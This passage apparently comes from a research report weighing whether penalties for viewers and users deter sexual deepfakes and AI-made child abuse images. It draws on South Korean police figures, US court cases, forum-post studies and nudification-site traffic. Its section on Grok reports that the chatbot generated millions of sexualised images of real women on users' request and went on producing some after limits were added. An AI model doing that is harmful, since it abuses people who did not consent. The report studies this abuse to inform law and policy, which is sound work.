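Before the law passed, some supporters argued that South Korea had to punish viewers to destroy the market. People post deepfakes for an audience, so a smaller audience should mean fewer deepfakes. The audiences were large. Korean journalist Ko Narin found one chat group for underage pupils at a single school that had more than 2,000 members. Where members swap images for free, police have no payments to trace and penalties can't lower a price, so the audience is the main thing a law can act on.

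The argument is weaker for people who make images for themselves or to humiliate a classmate in front of a few friends, since neither needs a large audience. Enforcement is also a problem. In the year after the law took effect, South Korean police caught 1,438 people for all kinds of deepfake crime, fewer people than that one group had as members. If a viewer's chance of a maximum fine were one in 10,000, the expected penalty would be 3,000 won, or a little over $2. Many viewers are probably also abroad. 백 and 박 cite an estimate by the company Security Hero that 53 percent of the people shown in deepfake pornography in 2023 were Korean, and so much material is unlikely to have only a Korean audience.

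Han Duck-soo, then prime minister, made a different case, closer to the norm argument, that many offenders were teenagers who did not realise that making and sharing these videos was a serious crime. 백 and 박 doubt this. In their reading, an Education Ministry survey shows that young people already know it is a crime and understand how much it hurts victims. But the ministry published that survey in December 2024, after months of news coverage and the new law, so it can't show what teenagers believed in the summer.

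### AI-made child abuse images and the Anderegg case

The Supreme Court accepted the market theory in 1990, when it let Ohio punish people for keeping sexual images of real children in their homes. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to extend the theory to images that involve no real child. The government had argued that computer-made images belonged to the same market as real ones. The Court found this implausible. It reasoned that if the two were indistinguishable, the computer-made images would drive out the real ones, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer could make the same picture. The Court offered no data to show that producers would switch to this less harmful substitute.

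In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit applied these precedents to generative AI. Prosecutors say that Steven Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, on his own laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and generated hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of children. They concede that the images show no real child. Meta had reported an Instagram account for sending such images to a minor, and police linked the account to Anderegg. He faces charges of producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and of transferring them to a child under 16.

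The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the appeal court upheld that decision. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects people who keep obscene material at home, and on the 2002 ruling. The court had "some concerns" about where those cases draw the line but said only the Supreme Court could move it. In a concurrence, the judge who wrote the opinion and a second judge asked the Supreme Court for new guidance, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*.

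The ruling covers only this defendant's possession at home, and the other three charges remain. Receiving the images can also be a crime. Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* describes a 2025 case in which another federal appeals court rejected a man's argument that he could not be convicted of receiving obscene anime images that showed no real children. Nearly everyone who has such images either made or received them, so prosecutors will usually have another charge available. The hard case is someone who generates images alone and shows them to nobody, because that is close to private possession. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether the Constitution protects it.

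PACT, a child protection group, objects that the models were trained on existing images and that prosecutors can't easily tell AI images from real ones. The second objection matters more for deterrence. If people with real abuse images can claim that a computer made them, prosecutors have to prove otherwise, and punishment for possessing real images becomes less certain.

English law has covered "pseudo-photographs" of children since the 1990s, so possessing a realistic AI-made sexual image of a child was illegal before the current models existed. In the United States, according to 백 and 박, more than 20 states have made it a felony to possess AI-made sexual images of children, and a few also punish viewing them. The states acted at different times, which could give researchers the natural experiment that is missing for older CSAM laws. Researchers would still need a measure of viewing in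 each state, and federal law already covered some of the same conduct.

### A proposal to cover fictional adults

South Korea may move in the opposite direction from the Seventh Circuit. Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, reports that lawmakers sent a bill to a parliamentary subcommittee in the summer of 2026 that would criminalize AI sexual images of fictional people who could be mistaken for real ones. Creating or distributing them would carry up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying or watching them up to three. The sponsors want to close a gap in existing law, under which a court in Goyang acquitted a man accused of sharing AI nudes in a Telegram chat room because the evidence did not establish that any of the women existed.

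The bill would make such cases easier to prove, but its penalties match the existing ones for deepfakes of real people. Users would then gain no legal safety by generating a fictional woman instead of a classmate. If some users would accept fictional images as a substitute, equal penalties remove one reason to choose that less harmful option. Nobody has measured how often users make that substitution. A lower penalty for fictional images would keep the incentive, but prosecutors would again have to prove that a victim was real to get the higher penalty.

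### South Korea's police figures

Recorded deepfake sex crimes in South Korea rose from 31 in 2020 to 550 in 2024, according to figures Jung reports from a state-funded institute. Other police counts for the same years differ.

| Year | Police crime statistics | Reports to police | Another police agency count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | – | – |
| 2021 | 259 | 156 | – |
| 2022 | 170 | 160 | 52 |
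| 2023 | 168 | 180 | – |
| 2024 | 550 | 964 (to 25 October) | 548 |

The first two columns from 2021 onwards come from 백 and 박, and the third comes from Yoon (2025), *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*. The counts for 2022 range from 52 to 170, which suggests that they are based on different definitions of the crime.

The police count rose 17-fold from 2020 to 2024, but 2020 is a poor starting point because South Korea created its specific deepfake offence in the middle of that year, so police had only about six months to record it. The 2021 count was more than eight times higher, and the count then fell by about a third. From 2021 to 2024 it roughly doubled, and nearly all of that rise happened in 2024.

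백 and 박 treat the 964 reports as the total for 2024, but The Korea Times (2024) shows that the count had already reached that number by 25 October. The full-year rise was therefore larger than the 436 percent they calculate.

Most of the surge came before the new offence. OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reports that police counted 297 cases in the first seven months of 2024, against 180 in all of 2023. Police began a crackdown on 28 August, during a public outcry. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* gives the daily rates for the first two periods below. The last two are calculated from the cumulative totals.

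| Period in 2024 | Reports a day |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August | 1.85 |
| 28 August to 25 September | 12.66 |
| 26 September to 25 October | about 5.1 |
| 26 October to 28 November | about 3.8 |

(The last row uses the 649 cases in The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. The article assigns them to January to November, but they match its own daily average of 6.98 only if they cover the 93 days from the start of the crackdown.)

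The Korea Times reported a drop from 17.57 reports a day in the second week of September to 2.86 in late October. Most of that drop came before the possession and viewing offence took effect on 16 October. A more likely explanation than deterrence is that victims who had kept quiet for months came forward together when the subject filled the news, and that the backlog then ran out. In late November, reports were still at about twice the rate of the first eight months of the year.

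Police then ran a year-long crackdown from November 2024 to October 2025 and recorded 1,553 false-video crimes, or about 4.3 a day. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) gives a broader total of 1,827 deepfake crimes, which includes AI-made or edited images of children. Recorded crime was higher in the first full year of the viewing offence than before it, although reports and recorded crimes may not be counted in the same way.

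In June 2026 police announced that deepfake crimes had fallen compared with the same months a year earlier, but did not say by how much. They credited tougher laws and the crackdown, according to 장 (2026), in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*. *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, ThreatCluster's summary of a Korean newspaper report, reports 419 deepfake arrests from January to July 2026. That is about 60 a month, half the 120 a month in the earlier crackdown, though the two counts may not cover the same offences.

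This fall deserves more weight than the one in October 2024 because police have been able to work undercover in cases with adult victims since June 2025, which should increase recorded crime. But police said they had concentrated on foreign-hosted sites and social media distributors, which may have left them less time for ordinary users. The comparison also starts from a period of unusually intense enforcement, so some decline was likely even without deterrence.

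Another official measure moved the other way. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the media regulator had more than 17,000 such videos up for review by August 2026, already more than in all of 2025. In 2024, the regulator asked for 23,107 deepfake sex videos to be removed or blocked. If each request followed a review, the number of reviews fell in 2025 and then rebounded, much as purchases of sex did in Northern Ireland after its ban.

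However, the regulator's count depends on how many videos are referred to it. Police asked for the deletion or blocking of 36,135 sexual videos of all kinds in the year to October 2025, and 37,687 in the next six months. South Korea also replaced its regulator in the autumn of 2025, which may have slowed its work and created a backlog. The rise may therefore reflect more deepfakes, more referrals or slower work.

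### Who the suspects are

Teenagers made up 74 percent of the 178 suspects police booked from January to July 2024, and about 81 percent of the 573 they had caught by late November. The share was nearly 62 percent in the following year, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025).

The number of teenagers caught rose even though their share fell, so the smaller share doesn't show that the law deterred them. If 62 percent applies to all 1,438 people caught in that year, about 890 were teenagers, compared with 463 in the first 11 months of 2024. The number of adults grew much faster, from 110 to almost 550. The new offence, which covers buying or keeping deepfakes, could explain part of that growth, but so could a change in where police looked.

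The heavier sentences don't apply to the youngest suspects. Of the 573 people caught in 2024, 94 were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. For them, any deterrence has to come from parents, school or the family court. Schools could also raise their chance of being caught, because classmates often know who made an image before the police do.

### How many people police catch only for watching

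The published figures don't show how many suspects used AI sexual-image tools. NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) reports 1,506 suspects in six months, including site operators, distributors, and people who bought, possessed or watched illegal material. Police gave one total for all of them, and it covers hidden-camera footage and child abuse images as well as deepfakes.

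The details suggest that police seldom catch all the viewers in a chat group. In those six months, they caught 181 people through 377 undercover investigations, or about one person for every two investigations. An officer who joined a large chat group and identified its members could in principle find hundreds of viewers.

Some people accused of more serious offences are also charged with possession. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) sent a case back to an appeal court in which the charges included making, distributing and possessing deepfakes. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that in September police arrested a Seoul officer accused of making more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew and sharing such material on Telegram. They found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession. He had allegedly continued for more than two years, so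 the 2024 law apparently did not stop him, although a police officer was more likely than most people to know about it.

In cases like these, the possession charge may add to a sentence, but police would have had grounds for arrest without it. Its separate deterrent effect depends on people who only watch or keep images, and there is no published count of how often police pursue them.

The English offences of creating and requesting took effect in February 2026, so there is no full year of police or court statistics for them. A first-year total would also be hard to interpret, because the count would start from zero whether the number of images rose or fell.

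### Separating deterrence from enforcement

The number of crimes that police record after a viewing ban is roughly

$R = q_c C + q_v V$

where $C$ is the number of making and sharing offences, $V$ is the number of viewing offences, and $q_c$ and $q_v$ are the shares of each that police record. Before the ban, the second term is zero. Suppose people commit 1,000 making and sharing offences a year and police record 20 percent, or 200. After a ban, making and sharing falls by 10 percent, but police try harder and record 30 percent, or 270. They also record 130 cases of viewing. The official total doubles to 400 in a year when the original crime became less common.

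The Korean data allow part of this calculation for digital sex crimes as a whole. In the 2024–25 crackdown, solved cases rose by 50 percent, recorded incidents rose by 35 percent, and the share that police solved rose from 69.5 to 77.3 percent. About three quarters of the growth in solved cases therefore came from the increase in recorded incidents, and the rest from police solving a larger share of them. But the number of recorded incidents also depends on police work and on what counts as a crime, so these figures don't show how many offences people committed.

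A breakdown of cases by act would help most. Sharing a deepfake was illegal both before and after October 2024, so a count of sharing cases would use the same definition throughout. Police would also need to publish how each case began, because cases that start with a victim's complaint depend less on police effort than those that start with an undercover officer or a phone search, although they still rise when the subject is in the news.

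Victim support records depend less on arrests than police records do, because people ask for help deleting images whether or not police find a suspect. In 2024, South Korea's central support centre helped 1,807 victims of fake or edited sexual images, more than three times the number of crimes in the police statistics. Of these victims, 92 percent were in their twenties or younger. These records still miss victims who don't know that an image exists, and a wider network of centres will attract more requests even if the number of victims stays the same.

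Researchers could also compare deepfakes with hidden-camera footage. The national crackdown covered both, and South Koreans have been forbidden to possess or watch hidden-camera footage since 2020. If the 2024 offence deterred viewers, demand for deepfakes should have fallen relative to demand for hidden-camera footage. This difference-in-differences design would compare kinds of material because the nationwide law leaves no unaffected region. It would need a measure of demand not based on arrests, such as searches or site visits, and it would mislead if viewers switched from one kind of material to the other.

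England and Wales could offer a better test. Sharing intimate deepfakes was already illegal there before 2026, so researchers can track that offence before and after creating and requesting them became crimes. Scotland and Northern Ireland make their own criminal law, and if their laws change on different dates from England's, researchers could make a comparison like the one Backus and Nguyen used for buying sex. Anonymous surveys in schools across the UK, with the same questions each year, could then show whether fewer teenagers in England and Wales had made such an image, including teenagers the police never found.

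## Deepfake websites and forums before and after legal shocks

Forum posts show how much fake sexual material people share or request each week and, unlike police records, don't depend on how hard the police are looking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts on three large forums before and after two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider cut it off. Posting rose on all three remaining forums, though it should have fallen if these events had deterred people.

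### Posts on three forums

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call two of the three forums Website A and Website B, because naming them could send them more visitors. Website A has a section for fake images of real people. The section's rules require the person shown to be an adult and at least somewhat famous. On Website B, uploaders choose tags for their posts, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third forum is 4chan, where most people post anonymously. The researchers counted posts on its "Adult Requests" board.

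The counts run from November 2024 to September 2025 and include 23 weeks after the House vote. The synthetic control for each section comes from other pornography sections on the same site. The table shows how far, on average, the weekly count was above or below that control after the vote.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in the placebo test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
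| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The increases are large on two of the sites, at about half of an average week's posts in Website A's fakes section and about a third on the 4chan board. The increase in Website B's AI section is only about a ninth of an average week's posts.

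The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags on Website B showed no significant change. Uploaders there choose their own tags, so a count can fall because people stop using a tag that might attract attention. The "AI-generated" tag also covers images of people who don't exist, so its count can grow without any increase in victims.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening text of 1,000 randomly chosen 4chan threads and found that 86.1 percent were requests for a fake sexual image, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. The 3,294 extra posts include replies to such requests and to other threads. At about 12 posts per thread, the increase amounts to roughly 280 extra threads a week, of which about 240 would be requests.

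### The placebo test

Like Backus and Nguyen with British regions, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked whether the gaps were unusual by treating each comparison section as if it had been the one affected. For each section they calculated

$R = \dfrac{\text{average squared gap after the event}}{\text{average squared gap before the event}}$

If a section's count was typically 50 posts away from its control before the event and 400 away afterwards, $R$ is 400² / 50² = 64. A section that was always hard to match gets a low ratio even if its later gap is big. For posts on Website A, $R$ was 79, so the typical gap grew about ninefold. None of the 26 comparison sections had a higher ratio.

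If the event had made no difference, the fakes section would have had a 1 in 27 chance of ranking first, or about 4 percent. The 4chan result has the biggest gap but the weakest statistical support. Only nine comparison boards on 4chan passed the researchers' quality checks, so the lowest probability the test could give was 1 in 10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because its probability is the lowest possible, but 10 percent does not meet the usual 5 percent threshold.

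The test also can't identify the cause of a gap. It shows that fakes on Website A diverged from ordinary pornography in a way that other sections didn't, but anything that affected only fakes in those months could have caused this.

### An early rise and an outage

Posts on Website A began to diverge from the control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have expected the law, since the Senate had passed the bill in February. But 16 March was also the deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act.

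Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore repeated the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but $R$ rose from 79 to 635. Part of that rise occurs because a control can match fewer weeks more closely. Even so, the rise suggests that the important change on Website A came before the House vote.

Better AI video tools, rather than a law, could also have started the rise. In February 2025 Alibaba released Wan 2.1, a downloadable model that turns a photo into a short video. A year later, Wan models had produced about two-thirds of the AI videos on 4chan's request board, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026). Better tools would increase fakes but not ordinary pornography, so a synthetic control made from ordinary pornography would attribute the increase to the law.

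The 4chan comparison is complicated by an outage that took down the whole site from 14 to 25 April 2025, ending three days before the vote. The request board was below its control before the outage and overtook it after 28 April. All the boards took until about 19 May to return to their earlier levels, so the data from the first three weeks after the vote also reflect how quickly users came back. People with requests may have returned sooner than people who browse. This can't easily explain a gap that lasted until September, but it makes the date when the rise began uncertain.

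### Separating the law from the closure

The House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes came one week apart, and the data are weekly, so the study can only estimate their combined effect. The two events could have had opposite effects on posting. For example, if people displaced by the closure added 900 posts a week to Website A and fear of the new law prevented 163, the net increase would be the observed 737, and the law would have reduced posting even though the total rose. The service provider may also have dropped MrDeepFakes because of the law, but nobody has confirmed this.

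But much of the increase probably came from people with no connection to MrDeepFakes. Over its lifetime, MrDeepFakes had 1,880 contributors who posted images or videos. Website A alone gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or roughly 2,550 over 23 weeks. The study may have counted some of them twice, because it treats anyone who returns after two months without posting as newly active. Others may have only watched videos on MrDeepFakes and started posting later.

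Publicity may have attracted some users. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) describes a jump in Google searches for one app in August 2021, after a British member of parliament called for a ban on it. Some of those searches were probably made out of curiosity.

The study provides little evidence about demand-side controls, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only publishing and threats to publish. Someone who posts a clothed photo of a classmate on 4chan and asks a stranger to make a fake nude of her doesn't violate the act, although the stranger who posts the result might. So most threads on the request board came from people the act gave no new reason to stop.

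The law was also new. The president signed it on 19 May 2025, three weeks into the study's "after" period, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up the required system for removing images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of removals on any of the sites. They conclude that users knew about the law but weren't deterred. A safer conclusion is that a law against publishing, which nobody had yet visibly enforced on these sites, didn't reduce posting there.

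Some users do follow changes in the law closely. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who wrote in August 2025 that British lawmakers were trying to extend the law to AI pornography of celebrities but that "UK bros are safe for now". English law already banned sharing such images, though not yet making them. One comment can't show what most users believe, but it suggests that users' beliefs about the law may matter as much as the law itself.

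### The 2018 closure of sex-advertising sites

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with an earlier American case. On 21 March 2018 Congress passed a package of laws against sex trafficking. Two days later Craigslist closed its personal ads, and on 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) studied the effects in 153 cities.

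Every city lost the sites at the same time, so no city could serve as an unaffected comparison. But their earlier use of the sites varied widely, from about 430 to 37,000 advertisements a month per 100,000 residents. If the closures had an effect, outcomes should have changed most in the cities that had used the sites most. Zeng and colleagues found no such pattern for prostitution arrests, recorded sex trafficking, killings of women or rapes.

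They attribute this result to displacement. Across 14 advertising sites, the number of advertisements dropped immediately after the closures but nearly recovered within six months. About 75 percent of the growth on the surviving sites went to foreign ones, outside the reach of American law.

Zeng and colleagues counted advertisements on both the closed sites and the surviving ones, so their evidence of displacement is stronger than the deepfake study's. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have no weekly counts for MrDeepFakes, so they can't compare what it lost with what other sites gained. Zeng and colleagues' evidence on harm is weaker, because it relies partly on arrests and the crime figures don't identify victims who sold sex.

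The two markets also differ in how much people lose when a site closes. People who sell sex need advertisements to earn a living and will look hard for another site, while people who share fake images for free lose a hobby and an audience. This suggests less displacement among people who post fakes, but moving is also easier for them because they have no customers to bring along.

Both cases concern supply-side controls. In research that Zeng and colleagues cite, closing one or two large online drug markets moved trade to the others, while action against individual sellers reduced sales without a matching rise elsewhere. If that result extends to buyers, punishing individuals could work better than closing the sites where they meet. It may not, because drug sellers have reputations that are hard to rebuild under a new name, while people who request fake nudes anonymously have no such reputation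 to lose.

### Who asks and who answers on 4chan

Cui and colleagues looked more closely at the same request board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. They used image-recognition software and language models to sort 80,366 posts and identified 16,876 requests, or about 410 a day. About three-quarters of the requests targeted people who weren't celebrities. Other users answered 22.6 percent of them. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the software had to match a face in the request with a face in the reply.

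Few people answer the requests. Cui and colleagues found 61 producers who used a consistent name and had each posted at least five fakes. Together they made about a fifth of the fake images and videos on the board, and one of them made 780. Requests peaked when that person opened new threads. Some of these producers set conditions, such as accepting only requests for fakes of women the requester knows personally, or favouring requests that include the woman's name.

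The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many people want fake images. People ask when they think someone will answer, so one busy producer can draw hundreds of requests from users who would otherwise not have asked. Another possible explanation for the rise after April 2025 is that a few skilled creators moved to 4chan when MrDeepFakes closed, which would have increased requests even if no more people wanted the images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't track individual producers, so they couldn't check this.

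Such a move could also have changed who was targeted. MrDeepFakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, whereas 4chan has no such rule. If former MrDeepFakes users started asking for images of people they knew, the displacement would be malign even if the number of images stayed the same. The evidence doesn't establish that this happened, because the larger share of private individuals among targets on 4chan may only reflect the sites' different rules.

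Demand-side controls are difficult to apply on 4chan because requests are free and over 90 percent of the board's posts carry no name. To identify anyone, police would have to get internet addresses from the site. The England and Wales offence of requesting such images began on 6 February 2026, ten days into the period that Cui and colleagues studied. Their data don't include posters' countries, so the peaks that one producer caused would hide a fall among British users.

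### Notices on paid requests at Civitai

Unlike 4chan, Civitai has user accounts and a record of who offered to pay. It also intervened mildly on some requests for a real person's likeness, posting a notice that only non-sexual images were allowed and giving that person a way to ask for the request's removal. Ghosh and colleagues checked which requests had the notice.

The notice appeared on 85.6 percent of the 299 non-sexual requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58.3 percent), where it mattered most. With so few sexual requests, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 78 percent, but the difference between the two groups is still unlikely to be due to chance.

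Civitai doesn't explain how it assigns the notice. If it relies partly on requesters to disclose that the person is real, the notice will tend to miss the users it is meant for, because those who want sexual images have a reason not to disclose this.

The figures don't show whether the notice discouraged anyone, because they cover only requests that were posted, not people who saw such a notice and gave up. Civitai banned all requests for real people in August 2024, but some continued to appear. Ghosh and colleagues didn't estimate how much the ban reduced them.

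Their data suggest that banning the most active requesters could help. The top 20 percent posted about 56 percent of the requests for real people, so banning them would remove more than half of those requests if none of these users opened new accounts or went elsewhere. The study doesn't follow users after they leave, so it offers no estimate of how many would.

### Visitors to nudification sites

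Forums capture only people who post. Most users of nudification tools upload a photo to a website and tell nobody, so visits to those websites are a better guide to the size of demand. The largest count comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 sites that together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The most popular site had over 9 million.

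That total counts someone who visits three of the sites as three visitors, and many visitors never make an image. The list also includes face-swapping and general editing tools that lack safeguards, whose users may want something harmless. On the other hand, the total leaves out Telegram bots, phone apps and the 21 listed sites for which ISD had no traffic data. The figures are SimilarWeb's modelled estimates, so they indicate scale only.

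Over half of visits to the ten busiest sites were direct, meaning people typed the address or used a bookmark. Another quarter came from search engines. The search warnings that state attorneys general asked for could therefore reach only a minority of visits, although they might reach a larger share of newcomers.

Comparing this count with Puglielli and Craanen's, which ISD published the year before, is not a reliable way to measure growth in demand. They found 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025. The later total is about twice as large, less than a year on, but it counts unique visitors rather than visits, and one visitor can make many visits. The search methods also differed. The 2025 study started from known tools and used SimilarWeb to find similar sites, while in 2026 ISD used search engines and links from social media, which turned up six times as many sites.

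These choices have a large effect on traffic estimates. ISD's ten busiest sites had about 54 million visits a month in the winter of 2025–26. Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates online deception, counted just over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the top nudification sites it tracks. The gap is much more likely to come from differences in which sites each list includes than from a fivefold rise in traffic within a few months.

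Indicator's count is more useful for judging the events of spring 2025 because it follows the same ten sites over time. Their traffic rose 4 percent in the six months to October, which gives no sign that the new law or the closure of MrDeepFakes reduced interest in nudification sites or sent many users to them. But the count has no comparison group, and if Indicator chose the sites because they were popular in October, it leaves out any that had lost popularity by then.

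### Traffic around the British offence

No before-and-after series of visits has been published so far for the new English offence, though it would be the most direct evidence on whether penalties for users reduce visits. ISD reports that 3.1 million of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026 came from the United Kingdom. That single total covers roughly two months before the offence and three weeks after it.

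The worldwide figures can't show whether the offence reduced British visits, because those were only about 2 percent of the total. If the offence had halved them, global traffic would have fallen by about 1 percent, far less than the month-to-month variation and the error in SimilarWeb's model.

SimilarWeb estimates traffic by country, so researchers could compare monthly visits from Britain with those from, say, Ireland and the Netherlands. They would have to allow for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make users appear to be in another country. Since July 2025, British law has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and the administrators of Website B encouraged users to avoid the checks with a VPN. If users did the same to hide from the police, the data would show fewer British visits and more foreign ones even though those users had not been deterred.

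### Grok before and after its limits

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought nudification to an ordinary social network. On X, users can reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and ask it to change the picture, and the result appears publicly below the original. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, people used it to undress women in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Cui and colleagues cite, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

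xAI restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. ISD searched X for public requests to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November and the start of April. About 33,000 of them date from February and 15,000 from March, so around 380,000 came before February.

The drop is large, but we can't attribute all of it to the limits. Most of the requests came between late December and 11 January, when the scandal was getting heavy news coverage, and a fad may already have been fading. ISD's search also relied on common phrases, so it would miss users who had learned to word their requests differently.

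*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) contradicts ISD's view that Grok had apparently stopped producing the images. This larger study collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. Around 3 percent of these, or 1,500, contained a sexualised image of a real person that the user had asked for, and such images appeared throughout the period. Private individuals made up 22.7 percent of the targets.

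Their broad definition includes putting someone in a revealing costume as well as removing clothes. About 42 percent of the requests behind these images involved removing clothes or showing more nudity. They also started collecting data after the limits took effect, so they can't tell how much the limits reduced these images, only that a steady flow remained.

Both limits were supply-side controls, but X would also be a good place to test the effect of the English offence of requesting an image, because the requests are public and dated, and X shows the country where an account is based. Researchers could compare British and American accounts before and after 6 February, but they would miss anyone who moved to the private version of Grok, where outsiders can't see the requests.

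## Whether the findings carry over to AI misuse services

Nudification tools differ in two important ways from the markets where governments have already punished buyers. Users can run a program on their own computer instead of using a service, which makes them harder to find. Users also often choose victims they know, who may guess who did it and go to the police. The table compares the tools with three earlier markets.

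| Feature | Buying sex | Illegal drugs | Booters | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 1 arrest per 70,000 purchases (Northern Ireland) | Perhaps 1 police record per 3,000 purchases (British Columbia) | Police seize customer lists | Varies from easy (app customers) to very hard (home users) |
| Switching supplier | May require travel | Requires another dealer | Takes minutes | Takes minutes |
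| Making it yourself | Impossible | Rare | Hard | Possible with a downloaded model |
| Price | About £213 a visit | Varies | $10 to $20 a month | Free, or about $0.31 an image |
| Typical user | Adult man | Casual or dependent | Often a teenager | Often young and casual |
| Victim who may report | Sometimes the seller | Usually none | Yes, but may not know the buyer | Yes, if they learn of the image |

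CSAM resembles nudification tools on price and switching, but a child in the images has little chance of learning who is watching.

### Who uses the tools and why

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, 3.2 percent said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake without consent. The share was 6.1 percent in the UK, 3.5 percent in Australia and 2.6 percent in the US. (The combined figure is lower than the average of the three, apparently because the larger American population counts for more.)

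People usually said they made deepfakes to try out the technology or show off, and shared them for fun. Someone who makes a picture as a joke gains little from it, so even a small expected penalty could deter them. But 22 percent of creators wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12 percent did it for money, and these users would probably be harder to deter.

The survey used online market-research panels, where a few people clicking at random can inflate a figure as low as 3 percent. Participants were more likely to report sharing fakes of men (56 percent) than of women (41 percent), which looks odd because 96 percent of the models that Hawkins and colleagues examined in detail targeted women. The survey may have picked up jokes between male friends that other research misses, or some answers may have been unreliable.

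It also asked only about what people had done since turning 18, so it doesn't cover schoolchildren. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a news report on the Australian politician's website, describes a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI or had a close friend who had. The share who were victims themselves must be lower, because several friends can report the same case.

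Some users are more determined. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports interviews with 28 people who make AI sexual content, most of it not of real people. Three admitted making sexual images of real people without consent. One had grown bored with pornography and wanted to make an AI model of a celebrity that nobody else had made, and another had trained a model on a stranger's face for a paying client. The interviewees came from communities that forbid such images, so the sample can't show how common this is, but some users clearly have the skills to make them without a nudification site.

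### What users believe about the law

Some users know about the law but don't fear it. *It Takes a Forum*, an analysis of 4chan and Reddit posts from June to November 2025, quotes a 4chan user who asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests. Another replied that it hadn't, and that people were still posting fakes of celebrities every day. Mears and Stafford would predict this lack of fear among people who see others go unpunished.

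Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia, where such abuse was already a crime. The perpetrators played down the harm, and none had faced legal consequences, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*. People under investigation may have been less willing to be interviewed, so the true rate of punishment is probably a little higher than zero. NZCity, a news site, reports that most of the offending was motivated by money or extortion, curiosity, revenge and approval from friends. This is a more malicious mix of motives than the large survey found, though ten perpetrators are too few to establish how common each motive is.

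Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and found that some people in countries with specific laws still reported offending. The laws therefore don't stop everyone, but to learn whether they reduce offending, researchers would need to know how many people would have offended without them.

Viewers of sexual deepfakes may have more to learn about the harm than makers do. In an American survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, most people thought making sexual deepfakes was unacceptable but were more accepting of searching for or watching them. Hedrih reports that 18 percent of adults in the 2026 survey had deliberately viewed one, more than five times as many as had made, shared or threatened to share one. If the British advertisements about booters worked by correcting a false belief that the attacks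 were harmless, a similar campaign might work better on these viewers than on the 4chan users.

### How easily police could find users

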